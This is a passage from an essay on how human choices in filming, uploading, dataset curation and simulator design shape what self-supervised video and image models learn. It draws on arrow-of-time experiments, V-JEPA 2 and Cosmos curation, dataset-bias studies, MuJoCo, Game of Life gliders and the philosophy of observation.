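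On UCF101, a popular collection of human action clips, the network was right 98% of the time. About 46% of the clips had black borders, which accounted for some of that success. Compression had left many of the borders not quite black, and their faint brightness changed over time in a pattern that looked different in reverse. When the researchers made the borders completely black, accuracy fell to 90%.

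They then took the 1,000 test clips on which the network was most confident and sorted them into 20 groups by the network's internal activity. In some groups, the camera consistently tilted down, and in others it zoomed in. If camera operators zoom in more often than they zoom out, a clip that zooms out is more likely to be running backwards. A network can use this rule without identifying anything the clip shows.

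About 73% of the clips had significant camera movement. To measure its effect, Wei and colleagues selected the clips that software could stabilise well by adjusting each frame to cancel the camera's movement. Accuracy on these clips was 88% before stabilisation and 75% after.

Video compression could also have revealed whether a clip was playing forwards or backwards, because an encoder that stores changes from earlier frames works in one direction. To test this, the researchers collected 16,900 shots from Vimeo that had never been compressed this way. They then made two copies with the common H.264 format, one compressed while running forwards and the other while running backwards. They trained and tested the network on every combination of the three versions, and accuracy always stayed between 58.1% and 59.1%. The compression therefore gave this network no usable clue, though a network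 that works from the pixels, as a video predictor does, might still find one.

After the cleaning, the network seems to have relied mostly on events in front of the camera. It was right on 81% of the cleaned Flickr clips, the same as people who watched equally short clips. On Kinetics, another collection of human actions, the network was right 79% of the time and people were right 83% of the time.

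A simulation of billiards gives cleaner evidence because it involves no camera operator. Wei and colleagues simulated balls under three conditions. In the first, the balls lost no energy to friction or collisions. Their motion then follows the same laws forward and backward in time, so the direction can't be detected, and the network was right exactly half the time. It was right 97% of the time when friction slowed the balls, and 95% when they lost energy in collisions. The network trained on these simulations was also right about 85% of shots from real tournaments.

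The borders and the zooms have different implications for the objection. A flickering border is much like the colour fringes that gave Doersch and colleagues' network its shortcut, a by-product of making the video that viewers hardly notice. A zoom reflects the interest of the person filming, who zooms in on a child at a birthday party because she is about to blow out the candles. A model that has to predict the next frame of such footage can reduce its error by anticipating what a person would want to see more closely, and representing what people find interesting helps it do that. The network in the experiment only had to detect zooms, so it gives no evidence that any model has learned to represent people's interests.

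### Cameras that nobody holds

A security camera may record for years from a position someone chose once. Nobody reframes the shot as events happen, so people can appear off-centre or partly hidden behind a door. The camera also keeps recording through hours when nothing happens. A predictor trained on this footage can't use deliberate centring or zooms as cues to what is important.

The camera's position still gives a rough indication of what somebody wanted to watch. A shopkeeper might install a camera above the till to catch thieves or to see how quickly staff serve customers, and the footage would be the same. Even a predictor that inferred the shopkeeper's purpose could not use it to predict the camera's movements, because the camera never moves. It would have to learn about thieves and customers from their behaviour in the shop.

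A driver moves a dashboard camera by steering, braking for pedestrians and stopping at red lights, even though nobody aims it during the drive. Predicting the next frame therefore involves predicting a person's decisions, as it does with a camera worn on a child's head. The road also stays near the middle of the picture for most of the journey, without anyone composing the shot.

Van Gansbeke and colleagues trained one network on 90,000 pictures from BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes, then fine-tuned it to label every part of a street scene, such as road, car or pedestrian. It scored 70.1, the same as a network first trained on ImageNet's carefully framed objects, so careful framing gave no measurable advantage on this task. The result is weak evidence about concepts, because a network that started from random values scored 65.0 in a similar test, so earlier training could account for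 only about five points. All of these networks also learned the categories from human labels in the final step.

The SmartVault's cameras, as Christiano and colleagues describe them, are closer to security cameras. The owners may have aimed one so that the diamond is in the middle of every frame. But on an ordinary night, the diamond is one of the easiest parts of the picture to predict, because it doesn't move. A predictor can get it right by copying the previous frame, without representing it as a diamond or even as an object. The predictor's errors will come mostly from things that change, such as shadows and passing guards.

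Treating the diamond as a single thing becomes more useful to the predictor once a thief picks it up and all its visible parts move together. As with Wentworth's bottle, this is true whether or not anyone meant to film it.

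## Who decides which videos a model learns from?

Developers of large video models usually discard clips in which hardly anything moves, so footage of an uneventful night in the SmartVault would probably never reach the training set. Discarding them is part of curation, which means choosing, filtering and rebalancing recordings before a model trains on them. Self-supervised learning doesn't require people to label the recordings, but somebody still has to choose them. The internet holds far more video than a team could watch, so developers leave most of this work to search engines and filtering software, which depend on earlier human choices.

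### What people upload

The people who film and upload videos make the first selection, before any researcher takes part. A family films a birthday party but not an ordinary Tuesday, and puts only some of its videos online. *YFCC100M* (2015) describes a collection of about 99.2 million photographs and 0.8 million videos that people uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and 2014 under licences that allow reuse. A model trained on this collection learns from what interested Flickr's users enough to record and share.

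More than half of the YouTube videos in one version of the Kinetics collection came from North America. *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700-2020 Human Action Dataset* (2020) suggests this may be because the researchers searched in English or because YouTube is more popular there. Platforms also remove some videos under their own rules, and users later delete or hide others. About 3% of YouTube videos disappear this way each year, according to *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700 Human Action Dataset* (2019).

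### Searching for verbs

For *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset* (2017), Kay, Carreira and colleagues first listed 400 things people do, such as mowing a lawn or shaking hands. No existing list was long enough, so they combined actions from earlier datasets, file titles from motion-capture recordings and suggestions from online workers. They then collected clips in four steps.

1. They searched YouTube for videos whose titles matched an action.
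2. Image classifiers found the moments where the action seemed to occur, and software cut out about ten seconds around each. Google had trained these classifiers on pictures that users favoured when they typed phrases like "climbing tree" into its image search.
3. Up to five online workers watched each clip without sound and said whether they could see a human performing the action. A clip needed at least three yeses.
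4. The researchers removed duplicates, and merged or dropped actions that were hard to tell apart.

This left 306,245 clips, each from a different video. Footage of a river with nobody in it could not be included. The procedure also favours actions that continue for the whole clip, such as riding a mule, over those that happen in stages.

*HowTo100M* (Miech, Zhukov and colleagues, 2019) is much larger, and nobody checked its videos one by one. The researchers started from WikiHow, a website with 120,000 how-to articles. They left out categories such as relationships and finance, and kept only tasks whose main verb was physical, like "make" or "build" but not "accept" or "feel". For each of the remaining 23,611 tasks, they searched YouTube for "how to" plus the task's name and considered the first 200 results. A video had to have English subtitles, at least 100 views and at least 100 spoken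 words. They ended up with 1.22 million videos, which would take about 15 years to watch.

The minimum number of words excludes a silent video of someone repairing a chair, even if the repair looks the same as in a narrated one. This exclusion affects even models that never receive the words. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) reports training V-JEPA, a Meta model that learns from the pictures alone, on HowTo100M, and describes the collection as "uncurated". That is fair compared with Kinetics, where workers approved every clip, but people still chose the website, the verbs and the cut-offs for HowTo100M.

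### The mixture behind V-JEPA 2

V-JEPA 2, the successor to V-JEPA, is a current model trained on such collections. Like the systems LeCun proposes, it learns by predicting a representation of missing parts of a video. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025, *V-JEPA 2*) trained it on a mixture called VideoMix22M and set each source's share by hand after trying different values.

| Source | Contents | Samples | Share of training |
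|---|---|---|---|
| Something-Something v2 | Short clips of movements, such as throwing something | 168,000 | 5.6% |
| Kinetics | Human actions | 733,000 | 18.8% |
| HowTo100M | Instructional videos | 1.1 million | 31.8% |
| YT-Temporal-1B | General YouTube videos | 19 million | 18.8% |
| ImageNet | Photographs, each repeated for 16 frames | 1 million | 25.0% |

General YouTube videos make up about 86% of the samples but less than a fifth of the training. Assran and colleagues also filtered them, partly to remove cartoons and clip art. Software cut the videos wherever the scene changed and dropped scenes shorter than four seconds, leaving 316 million scenes. DINOv2, Meta's self-supervised image encoder, turned the middle frame of each scene into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar pictures. A clustering program then used these embeddings to sort the scenes into 1.5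 million groups.

The researchers took clips from four reference collections: Kinetics, Something-Something, COIN (instructional videos) and EpicKitchen (people cooking at home). They assigned each clip to the nearest group and kept only groups that received at least one. This left about 210,000 groups, or 14%, containing 115 million scenes. The filter would remove a shot unlike anything in the four collections, but a shot of waves in an empty bay might stay because it resembles a surfing clip.

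The researchers then weighted the surviving groups. The weight of group c is

w(c) = sum over the reference collections d of w(d) × N(d,c) / N(d)

Here N(d,c) is the number of clips from collection d in the group, N(d) is the total number of clips in that collection, and w(d) is the importance the researchers gave it. They set w(d) to 0.7 for Kinetics, 0.125 each for Something-Something and COIN, and 0.05 for EpicKitchen. A group with 1% of the Kinetics clips and nothing else gets a weight of 0.007, so training draws on it 14 times as often as a group with only 1% of the EpicKitchen clips, which gets a weight of 0.0005.

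The list of actions that Kay and colleagues drew up for Kinetics in 2017 also influenced which general YouTube videos V-JEPA 2 learned from. This curation improved results on Kinetics, COIN and Something-Something, the same collections that had guided the selection, but made almost no difference on ImageNet, which had not been used as a reference.

### What a world model leaves out

NVIDIA's Cosmos models generate video for developers of robots and self-driving cars. For the latest, *Cosmos 3* (2026), NVIDIA started with 3 billion source videos and kept 347.7 million clips for the first stage of training. Cosmos 3 also learns from text, so it is not strictly a predictor, but NVIDIA describes its filters in unusual detail.

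Software first cuts each video wherever the shot changes, because the developers wanted the model to learn only changes that are physically possible. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), which describes the first version of Cosmos, gives the example of a film that jumps from a kitchen in New York to lions on the savanna. For Cosmos 3, the software also crops black borders and removes near-duplicates. Other models then sort the clips into 47 categories, score their visual appeal and technical quality, and check for about 100 faults. The developers reject split screens, rotated videos and static videos, but keep clips with minor faults, such as motion blur.

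These rules make sense for a product that has to generate usable video, but they also remove some of the footage least shaped by a photographer, such as video from a camera lying on its side or left running in an empty room. The first Cosmos filters also removed clips with abrupt, random camera movement and the 15% that scored lowest on a quality model trained on human ratings.

*World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025), which describes the version before Cosmos 3, reports that NVIDIA cut 35 million hours of video into more than 6 billion clips and kept about 4% of them, compared with 30% for the first version. The developers excluded video games and cartoons to keep the data close to the physical world, but they also sped up videos of robots that moved too slowly, to make the pace consistent across datasets. Like the slow-motion clips in online collections, the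 sped-up videos no longer show how long things really take.

Developers also adjust how often different subjects appear. For the first Cosmos, NVIDIA aimed for 20% nature footage, 16% hands and object manipulation, and 11% driving, among other categories. It increased the share of human actions and reduced the share of landscapes. For a later set about human movement, a clip qualified only if people appeared in more than 40% of its frames, no more than eight people appeared at once, and at least one person filled 3% of the picture.

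Such filters are common. *Hy-Nomas* (2026), which describes a model that generates interactive worlds, also filters clips by motion, clarity and attractiveness. But rejected clips can still be useful. *VidaForge* (2026) reports training V-JEPA 2 separately on accepted, rejected, random and mixed clips. The mixture gave the best results, though it beat the random selection by less than one percentage point.

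### From 17 billion pictures to 1.7 billion

Curation can also counteract the habits of the people who took the pictures. For *DINOv3*, Meta's successor to DINOv2, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) started with about 17 billion pictures from public Instagram posts, which the platform had already moderated, and used clustering to reduce them to 1.689 billion.

1. DINOv2 turned each picture into an embedding.
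2. A program sorted the embeddings into 200 million clusters, or about 85 pictures each on average. The method, k-means, places a centre for each cluster, assigns every picture to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its pictures, and repeats.
3. The program then clustered the centres themselves into 8 million groups, and clustered those into 800,000, then 100,000, and finally 25,000.
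4. To choose the pictures, it sampled in a balanced way from the largest groups, then from the smaller groups within them, and so on down to single pictures.

A very common subject fills many of the 200 million small clusters, so drawing equally from each cluster would still favour it. The repeated clustering merges these clusters into larger groups. The final set averages about 68,000 pictures for each of the 25,000 largest groups. If one group held 200 million pictures of sunsets and another held 50,000 of lathes, the set could keep nearly all the lathes but only a small fraction of the sunsets.

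The number of sunsets the model trains on therefore no longer depends on how much Instagram users like them. However, DINOv2 now determines what counts as a separate subject. If its embeddings distinguish many breeds of dog but barely distinguish one kind of gravel from another, a balanced sample will contain far more dogs than gravel.

Siméoni and colleagues added a second set by retrieval, searching the same Instagram pictures for ones that resemble chosen reference pictures. They followed a procedure from *DINOv2* (2023). For a large reference collection, the program finds a fixed number of close matches, such as four, for each picture. For a small one, it divides the available pictures into 100,000 clusters and takes 10,000 pictures from every cluster that contains more than three reference pictures, up to a million per collection.

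The reference pictures for DINOv2 included ImageNet and a collection of landmarks. ImageNet's makers chose its categories, many of them animal species, and used search engines to find pictures for them. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) describes a training set of 161 million pictures. The developers retrieved about five-sixths of these from 2 billion web images because they resembled reference pictures like DINOv2's. Siméoni and colleagues also added ImageNet itself to DINOv3's training data, and a tenth of the training batches contained only ImageNet pictures.

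ImageNet also has a less direct influence. The encoder that compared pictures for DINOv2's training set had learned from ImageNet, according to *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026). DINOv2 then helped select the data for DINOv3 and V-JEPA 2, and DINOv3 helped select 200 million pictures for *SigLino* (2025). None of these steps requires anyone to label the new pictures. It is hard to say how much of ImageNet's original choice of subjects survives them all.

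### How words get in without captions

Language can affect the selection even when the model being trained never receives any text. The first Cosmos developers had categories for their videos but no labelled examples. They used a vision-language model, which learns from pictures and text, to choose the best category name for each example clip, based on eight frames. They then trained a faster classifier on these labels and used it to filter the whole collection. For Cosmos 3, vision-language models sort the clips directly.

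A predictor trained on the surviving clips would not be given these names, but the names would have influenced which clips it was trained on. If the categories included "cooking" but had no name for the way smoke drifts through a room, developers could easily ask for more cooking, but not for more drifting smoke. Language's influence is still limited, because a cooking clip shows the smoke above the pan, and a predictor has to account for it whether or not anyone has named it.

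### Guessing where a picture came from

If selection matters, datasets collected in different ways should look different. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, tested this by training a classifier to identify which of 12 datasets a picture came from. They compared datasets with each other because the only way to compare one with the visual world is to collect another dataset. The classifier was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing. With pictures cropped to show only a car, it picked the right one of five datasets 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. One dataset favoured side views and another had many racing cars.

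Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with a modern network and three huge collections: YFCC from Flickr, CC from the wider internet, and DataComp from Common Crawl, an organisation that copies much of the web. The network correctly identified which collection a new picture came from 84.7% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing, although many researchers had hoped that larger and more varied collections would solve the problem. As a control, they drew the supposed datasets at random from a single collection, so the network had no general pattern to learn and could only try to memorise individual pictures.

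They also tried all 20 combinations of three datasets from a list of six. Accuracy was above 80% in 16 of them. The other four are the only ones that include both DataComp and LAION, which come from Common Crawl. Collections from the same source are apparently harder to tell apart.

One of their results bears directly on self-supervised models. They trained a network on the combined pictures without source labels, then fitted a simple classifier to its representations to predict each picture's source, as Ramos and colleagues did for camera settings. The classifier was right about 78% of the time.

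In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) investigated what information in a picture reveals which dataset it came from. They removed different kinds of information from the pictures and trained a new classifier on each version.

| What the classifier received | Correct |
|---|---|
| Original pictures | 82.0% |
| Pictures compressed and rebuilt by another network | 77.4% |
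| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Estimated distance of each point from the camera | 73.1% |
| A map of which kind of object is where | 69.8% |
| A one-sentence description | 63.8% |
| The picture's average colour | 48.5% |
| Nothing (guessing) | 33.3% |

Rebuilding a picture should remove many traces of file compression, but it lowered accuracy only slightly, so the differences seem to go well beyond the processing traces that cameras leave. Even a one-sentence description of a picture was often enough to identify its collection, which means the collections differ in subject matter that people can describe. For example, YFCC has many outdoor scenes with people, while DataComp has many digital graphics. The scores can't be added up, because the same information survives in several versions. Outlines may do better than sentences just because they keep more detail.

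The differences carry over into models' output. Zeng and colleagues trained a separate image generator on each collection, and a classifier could tell the generators' pictures apart 77.6% of the time.

These experiments probably understate how much people shape the data, because they can detect only differences between collections. If photographers everywhere hold the camera upright and put the subject in the middle, that habit doesn't help identify which collection a picture came from. Torralba and Efros note that such habits may be similar across datasets.

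### Pictures without people

Asano, Rupprecht and colleagues (2021) built *PASS*, a collection of pictures for self-supervised learning, to raise fewer problems of privacy and copyright. They started with YFCC's 100 million items and kept the 17 million photographs with permissive enough licences. Removing damaged and single-colour files left 10 million, and removing pictures in which software detected faces or bodies left 6 million. The researchers then allowed at most 80 pictures per photographer and drew 1.4 million at random. Finally, paid annotators spent three weeks looking for people, body parts or personal information that the software had missed, and flagged about 2% of the pictures.

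Asano and colleagues used no search terms or category labels, so PASS avoids the selection by category name that shaped Kinetics and ImageNet. Networks trained on PASS did about as well on new tasks as networks trained on ImageNet, even at estimating human poses after some further training. But the process still relied on a human category, "person", which the detection software and the annotators applied to every picture they checked. Pictures of buildings and furniture could stay, and a model may learn something about people from the things they make.

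Every picture also shows something that a Flickr user thought worth photographing and sharing, although the limit of 80 pictures per user stops a few enthusiasts from dominating the collection. The pictures that include a location, about 552,000 of them, come mainly from the United States, Europe and Japan. Asano and colleagues warn that pictures from less developed countries may come from tourists, who tend to photograph what they expect to find there.

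## What does a simulator take for granted?

A programmer has to define a simulated world before any video of it can be generated, and seems to divide that world into objects in the process. The objection to raw data therefore looks strongest for simulated video, even though it needs no photographers, uploaders or search terms. But a predictor receives only the images, not the programmer's description, so the strength of the objection depends on how much of that description can be inferred from the images.

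### A falling box

MuJoCo (short for "multi-joint dynamics with contact") is a physics simulator that Google DeepMind acquired in 2021 and later open-sourced. Developers use it to train robots before trying them on real hardware. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025) describes a framework for this training, which can also use rendered images of the simulated scene.

One example in MuJoCo's *Overview* is a ten-line scene with a red floor, a light and a green box floating a metre above the floor. The file declares the box as a body, gives it a shape and adds a "free joint", which lets it move and turn in any direction. Without a joint, the box would stay fixed in the air. The simulator then stores these quantities, among others.

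| Quantity | Value at the start | Does it change during the run? |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the box | (0, 0, 1) | Yes |
| Orientation, as four numbers | (1, 0, 0, 0) | Yes |
| Velocity | (0, 0, 0) | Yes |
| Rate of rotation | (0, 0, 0) | Yes |
| Time | 0 | Yes |
| Shape and colour | Green box | No |
| Mass | Calculated from the shape, at the density of water | No |
| Friction | Default value | No |
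| Gravity | 9.81 metres per second squared, downwards | No |

The simulator state consists of the quantities that change, which here are 14 numbers. According to MuJoCo's *Simulation*, the state of a scene with artificial muscles would also include how strongly each muscle is activated.

At each step, the simulator finds the acceleration a from the equation

M a + c = τ + Jᵀ f

Here M is the inertia of the bodies, c collects gravity and the effects of rotation, τ is the force from motors and other outside pushes, f is the force from contacts, and Jᵀ converts contact forces into forces on the joints. While the box is in the air, only gravity acts on it. A standard update rule, which MuJoCo's *Computation* sets out, then moves the scene forward by a short time h:

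v(t + h) = v(t) + h a(t)

q(t + h) = q(t) + h v(t + h)

Here v is velocity and q is position. Suppose the time step h is 0.01 seconds. After one step, the box is falling at 0.0981 metres per second from a height of 0.9990 metres. After two steps, its speed is 0.1962 metres per second and its height is 0.9971 metres. A real box in a vacuum would be at 0.9980 metres, about a millimetre higher. A shorter time step would reduce the error but take more computing, and the user chooses how to balance the two.

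The designer can also add a camera with a position, direction and field of view. The camera has no effect on the physics, so the box is already an entry in the program's data before anyone draws a picture of it. MuJoCo keeps the positions of all bodies in one long list instead of a separate record for each, so programmers would not call it "object-oriented". The list still has places reserved for the box but none for the gap between the box and the floor.

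### Solid mugs and creeping boxes

Some of a simulator's rules exist for convenience. For example, a mug loaded into MuJoCo looks hollow in the rendered images, but MuJoCo detects collisions using the mug's convex hull, the shape it would have if tightly wrapped. A ball dropped into the mug therefore bounces off the open top, unless the designer has built the mug from several convex pieces.

MuJoCo also makes contact slightly soft, so a box resting on a slope creeps downhill, however rough the surface, unless the user switches on an extra correction. Its developers chose this model partly because a computer can solve its equations efficiently. They regard it and the usual hard-contact models as different approximations to reality.

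A model that predicts MuJoCo video would have to learn about the lids and the creeping, since they affect what happens next. Like the compression traces in photographs, they come from human decisions and are not part of most people's idea of a mug or a box.

### What changes from run to run

Robots trained in one fixed simulation often fail on real hardware, so developers vary the simulation at random, a practice called domain randomization. NVIDIA's *Domain Randomization & Sim2Sim* suggests varying friction and centre of mass, adding noise to sensors and motors, and occasionally pushing the robot. Strands Labs' *Domain randomization* describes a tool for MuJoCo with separate switches for colour, lighting, physics and position. Its example varies colour and lighting but keeps physics and position fixed. An example in ManiSkill's *Domain Randomization* varies the camera, which points at a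 chosen spot. Each run shifts it by up to 2.5 centimetres along each axis and turns it by up to 7.5 degrees about each.

These settings determine which properties occur together in the data. If a tool draws colour and friction independently, a predictor will learn that appearance doesn't indicate how slippery something is, though in a real kitchen a glossy floor is often slippery. The Strands Labs tool has no setting that makes a box break in two, so its runs contain no examples of this for a predictor to learn from.

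### Simulators without objects

A grid-based fluid simulator divides space into small cells and stores a few numbers in each, such as the pressure, the velocity of the fluid and perhaps the density of smoke. The update rule calculates how fluid and smoke flow between cells, without using a list of bodies. When the smoke forms a ring, people see it drift across the room, but no variable in the program represents the ring. The programmer still chose the size of the cells and decided to track smoke at all.

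Conway's Game of Life is simpler still. It is a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three becomes alive, and every other cell is dead. Yet people who watch it soon start talking about gliders. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears after four steps, one cell further down and one further to the right:

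```
start        after four steps

. # . .      . . . .
. . # .      . . # .
# # # .      . . . #
. . . .      . # # #
```

No cell has moved, and only one of the five original cells is alive in both pictures. Gliders are not part of the rule either. *Which "Life"-Like Systems Have Gliders?* investigates whether gliders exist under many similar rules. This is possible because people define a glider by its behaviour, as a small pattern that travels across the grid.

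If a network trained on the Game of Life learned to track gliders, it could not have learned the concept from the programmer's variables. It would probably have learned it for the reason Wentworth gives for bottles, which is that the pattern holds together and helps predict what happens far away.

### Finding a glider inside a model

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses gliders as a miniature version of the SmartVault problem. In its example, scientists who do not know the rule of Life observe the grid through two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. At every step, each sensor reports whether its cell is alive, and each detects a live cell on 0.1% of steps. If the sensors were independent, A would detect a live cell and B would do so exactly 100 steps later on 0.0001% of steps. This happens on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often, because a glider takes four steps to move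 one cell diagonally and so 100 steps to get from A to B. The scientists suspect that something travels between the sensors, and they call it a glider without knowing what it consists of.

They then train a model to predict the readings. Suppose it works by filling a grid at random, running the rule of Life and reading off the two cells. It predicts well, but none of its variables represents a glider. ARC proposes looking for the reason the model produces the correlation. Treating all the cells as independent explains none of it. Adding that five particular cells sometimes form a glider, which then meets no obstacle on its way to B, gives a predicted rate of about 0.004%, which is still too low but far closer. To decide whether a glider caused a particular pair of readings, one would check whether those five cells formed a glider in the model's grid and whether its path was clear. ARC hopes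 the same method could find everyday objects in a model that represents the world in terms of fundamental physics.

Some patterns in Life, called glider guns, produce a stream of gliders. An explanation in which gliders form by chance doesn't cover those, so the method might reject a real glider as an anomaly. ARC proposed a remedy but was not sure it would work.

People influenced this example mainly by choosing where to put the sensors. If the scientists had put both in the same row, 25 cells apart, no undisturbed glider could have set off both, and there would have been no such correlation to explain. The grid would still have contained just as many gliders.

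### Two programs, the same pictures

Even when a designer stores a convenient variable, such as a ball's height, a network may not recover it from the pictures. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that unlabelled data alone do not determine a single set of underlying factors.

A simple case shows why. Suppose a programmer generates pictures of a ball from two independent variables, z₁ for its height and z₂ for its brightness. Each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Another programmer uses different variables:

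u₁ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2

u₂ = (z₂ − z₁) / √2

On a graph of z₁ against z₂, the pictures form a round cloud of points, and switching to the new variables turns the axes by 45 degrees. The cloud looks the same after the turn, so u₁ and u₂ are also independent and normally distributed. The other programmer's code sets the height to (u₁ − u₂) / √2 and the brightness to (u₁ + u₂) / √2, and produces the same pictures equally often. But neither of its variables is height or brightness, and raising the ball changes both. Nobody could tell which program had made the pictures, however many they had.

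The theorem extends this to any two or more independent variables, as long as they have a probability density. Infinitely many alternative sets always exist in which every new variable depends on every old one. If the distribution is not normal, one can stretch each variable until it is normal, rotate the axes and then undo the stretching.

Real learning methods are biased toward some solutions, so they might still find the designer's variables. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models on seven collections of pictures with known factors, using six methods intended to separate those factors. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the models separated them. The method and the strength of its bias together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random numbers used in training. The researchers found no reliable way to pick out the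 good models without labels.

The theorem concerns separate pictures, while video also shows how they change over time. If the ball falls without changing brightness, z₁ changes and z₂ stays constant, but u₁ and u₂ both change. A learning method that favors variables that stay constant could use this difference to find height and brightness. Locatello and colleagues suggest time as a promising source of information for separating such variables.

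### Pendulums on video

In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) tried to recover a system's variables from video using a three-stage method. They filmed or simulated nine systems, including pendulums, a lava lamp and flames. Each frame contained 49,152 numbers (128 by 128 pixels in three colours), but two numbers, the angle and the angular velocity, fully describe a single swinging pendulum.

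1. A network received two successive frames, compressed them into a shorter list of numbers and predicted the next two. It needed two frames because a single one does not show how fast the pendulum is moving.
2. An algorithm estimated how many independent variables those lists contained. It used the fact that on a line, doubling the distance from a point takes in about twice as many neighbouring points, while on a surface it takes in about four times as many.
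3. Another network compressed the lists again, into exactly that number of variables.

For the single pendulum, the estimated number of variables was 2.05, according to Columbia Engineering. For a double pendulum, which has one arm hanging from another and needs four variables, it was 4.7. The researchers rounded their estimates to the nearest even number because positions and velocities come in pairs, an assumption from human physics that the network had not learned from the video.

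Columbia Engineering (2022) reports that two of the program's four variables for the double pendulum loosely matched the angles of the arms. The researchers compared the other two with velocities, energies and various combinations, but found no good match. Each time they restarted the program, it found different variables, but the same number of them.

The learned variables still contained much of the usual information. Chen and colleagues gave another small network the correct measurements for 30% of the data and trained it to calculate them from the learned variables. Its error was about 6 degrees for the angle of the single pendulum, and about 10 degrees for each arm of the double pendulum. It was less accurate on speed, with errors of 88 and 127 degrees per second for the double pendulum's two arms.

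*Aligning AI-driven Discovery with Human Intuition* (Zhang, Goldfeder and Lipson, 2024), presented at a 2026 workshop, repeated the test on the same nine systems. It compared Chen and colleagues' approach with a new one that also learns how the variables change over time and penalises sudden jumps between frames. It also used a different algorithm to count the variables.

| System | Variables needed | Chen and colleagues' approach, repeated | With the preference for smoothness |
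|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 2.15 | 2.17 |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 3.52 | 4.02 |
| Elastic pendulum | 6 | 4.46 | 6.00 |
| Reaction-diffusion | 2 | 2.17 | 2.17 |
| Lava lamp | Unknown | 5.05 | 4.99 |
| Flames | Unknown | 10.39 | 8.01 |

The variable count is fairly dependable for simple systems and much less so for complicated ones. The original estimate for the flames was 24. The reaction-diffusion system simulates chemicals that spread and react. Its moving wave needs only two variables, far fewer than the simulator stores as concentrations across a whole grid. In that case, even a perfect learner would not need to reproduce the simulator state.

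The preference for smoothness also brought the learned variables for the single pendulum closer to the textbook ones. The mutual information between the two sets, a measure of how well one can be inferred from the other, rose from 0.48 to 0.68. For the double pendulum it rose only from 1.35 to 1.39, which is within the variation between runs. The improved variables still differed from the textbook ones. For example, one variable for the single pendulum was a complicated combination of sines of the angle.

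Both approaches learned from the same videos, so the improvement came from a change to the learner, not from the data. Zhang and colleagues chose that change because the quantities physicists use, such as angles, rarely jump from one moment to the next. But a designer with no interest in human physics might also prefer variables that change smoothly.

### What the pictures reveal

A predictor has to account for a choice built into a simulator only if the choice affects the pictures. The creeping boxes, the lids on the mugs and the missing link between gloss and friction all affect the pictures, so a predictor that ignores them will make worse predictions.

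Many of the designer's other choices don't show in the video. A table looks the same whether it is a single body or a top and four legs fixed together. MuJoCo describes a jointed arm by the angles of its joints, while many game engines store the position and orientation of each part separately and add rules to keep the parts together. For an example arm holding a cylinder on a string, MuJoCo needs 13 velocities to describe the motion, while an engine that tracked the four bodies separately would need 24. Mass can be hidden too, because light and heavy boxes fall at the same rate. A predictor can learn nothing about a box's mass until the box pushes against something.

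The division into objects lies somewhere in between. Like the stolen diamond, a moving box is easier to predict as one thing, and the simulator provides many examples. But the predictor that Christiano and colleagues imagined, with a node for every position in space, could produce the same video. It would have to update many nodes whenever the box moved, so a learner that favoured short descriptions would probably represent the box as a single object instead.

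## Could any dataset be free of human choices?

The box in a MuJoCo scene exists because somebody typed it into a file. Philosophers and historians of science have argued for decades that even records that seem much closer to nature, such as thermometer readings and photographs of distant galaxies, depend on the people who make them. They describe several kinds of dependence, some of which affect human observers much more than machines that learn from recordings.

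### Seeing with a theory

In 1958, the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson called seeing "theory-laden". *Disambiguating the theory dependence of observation thesis* quotes his explanation that "observation of x is shaped by prior knowledge of x". Hanson imagined the astronomers Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler watching the sun at dawn. The images on their retinas may be identical, but Tycho, who thinks the sun travels round the earth, sees the sun climb, while Kepler, who thinks the earth turns, sees the horizon sink.

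Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, took up the idea in 1962. In one of his examples, psychologists briefly showed people playing cards of the wrong colour, such as a black four of hearts. People reported seeing an ordinary red one, and needed several more looks to describe the card correctly. A camera would record the black heart as black, whatever its owner expected. Hanson's dawn and Kuhn's cards both concern how people interpret the light that reaches their eyes, whereas a recording is complete before anyone interprets it.

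The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) retells another of Kuhn's examples, a swinging pendulum, which applies better to recordings. An Aristotelian physicist, who thinks of the pendulum as a stone being held back from falling, would measure its weight, its starting height and the time it takes to come to rest. Galileo, who thinks of each swing as part of a circle, would measure the radius, the angle and the time per swing. Even if every number in the Aristotelian's tables were accurate, a predictor trained on them could not learn that longer pendulums swing more slowly, because the tables contain neither the length nor the time per swing.

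Scientists can often correct for the influence of a theory. Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier disagreed about whether oxygen existed, but when they tested a gas by mixing it with another over water, they reported the same water levels. *Terminal obsession* argues that one can remove the influence of any particular theoretical term by tracing an observation back through the physical process that produced it. This method deals with one assumption at a time, and it would be much harder to produce a record with no assumptions behind it at all.

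### What an experiment leaves out

The philosopher Patrick Suppes described how little of an experiment usually reaches the theory it is meant to test. Suppes (1962), in *Models of Data*, takes an example from the psychology of learning. A person sits in front of two keys. On each of 600 trials, a signal light comes on, the person presses a key, and another light then marks one of the keys as the right one. The theory being tested has a single number, θ, for how fast people learn. If p is the probability of pressing a key, then after the light marks that key as right, the probability becomes

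(1 − θ) p + θ

and after the light marks the other key, it becomes (1 − θ) p. With θ at 0.1, a probability of 0.5 would rise to 0.55 or fall to 0.45.

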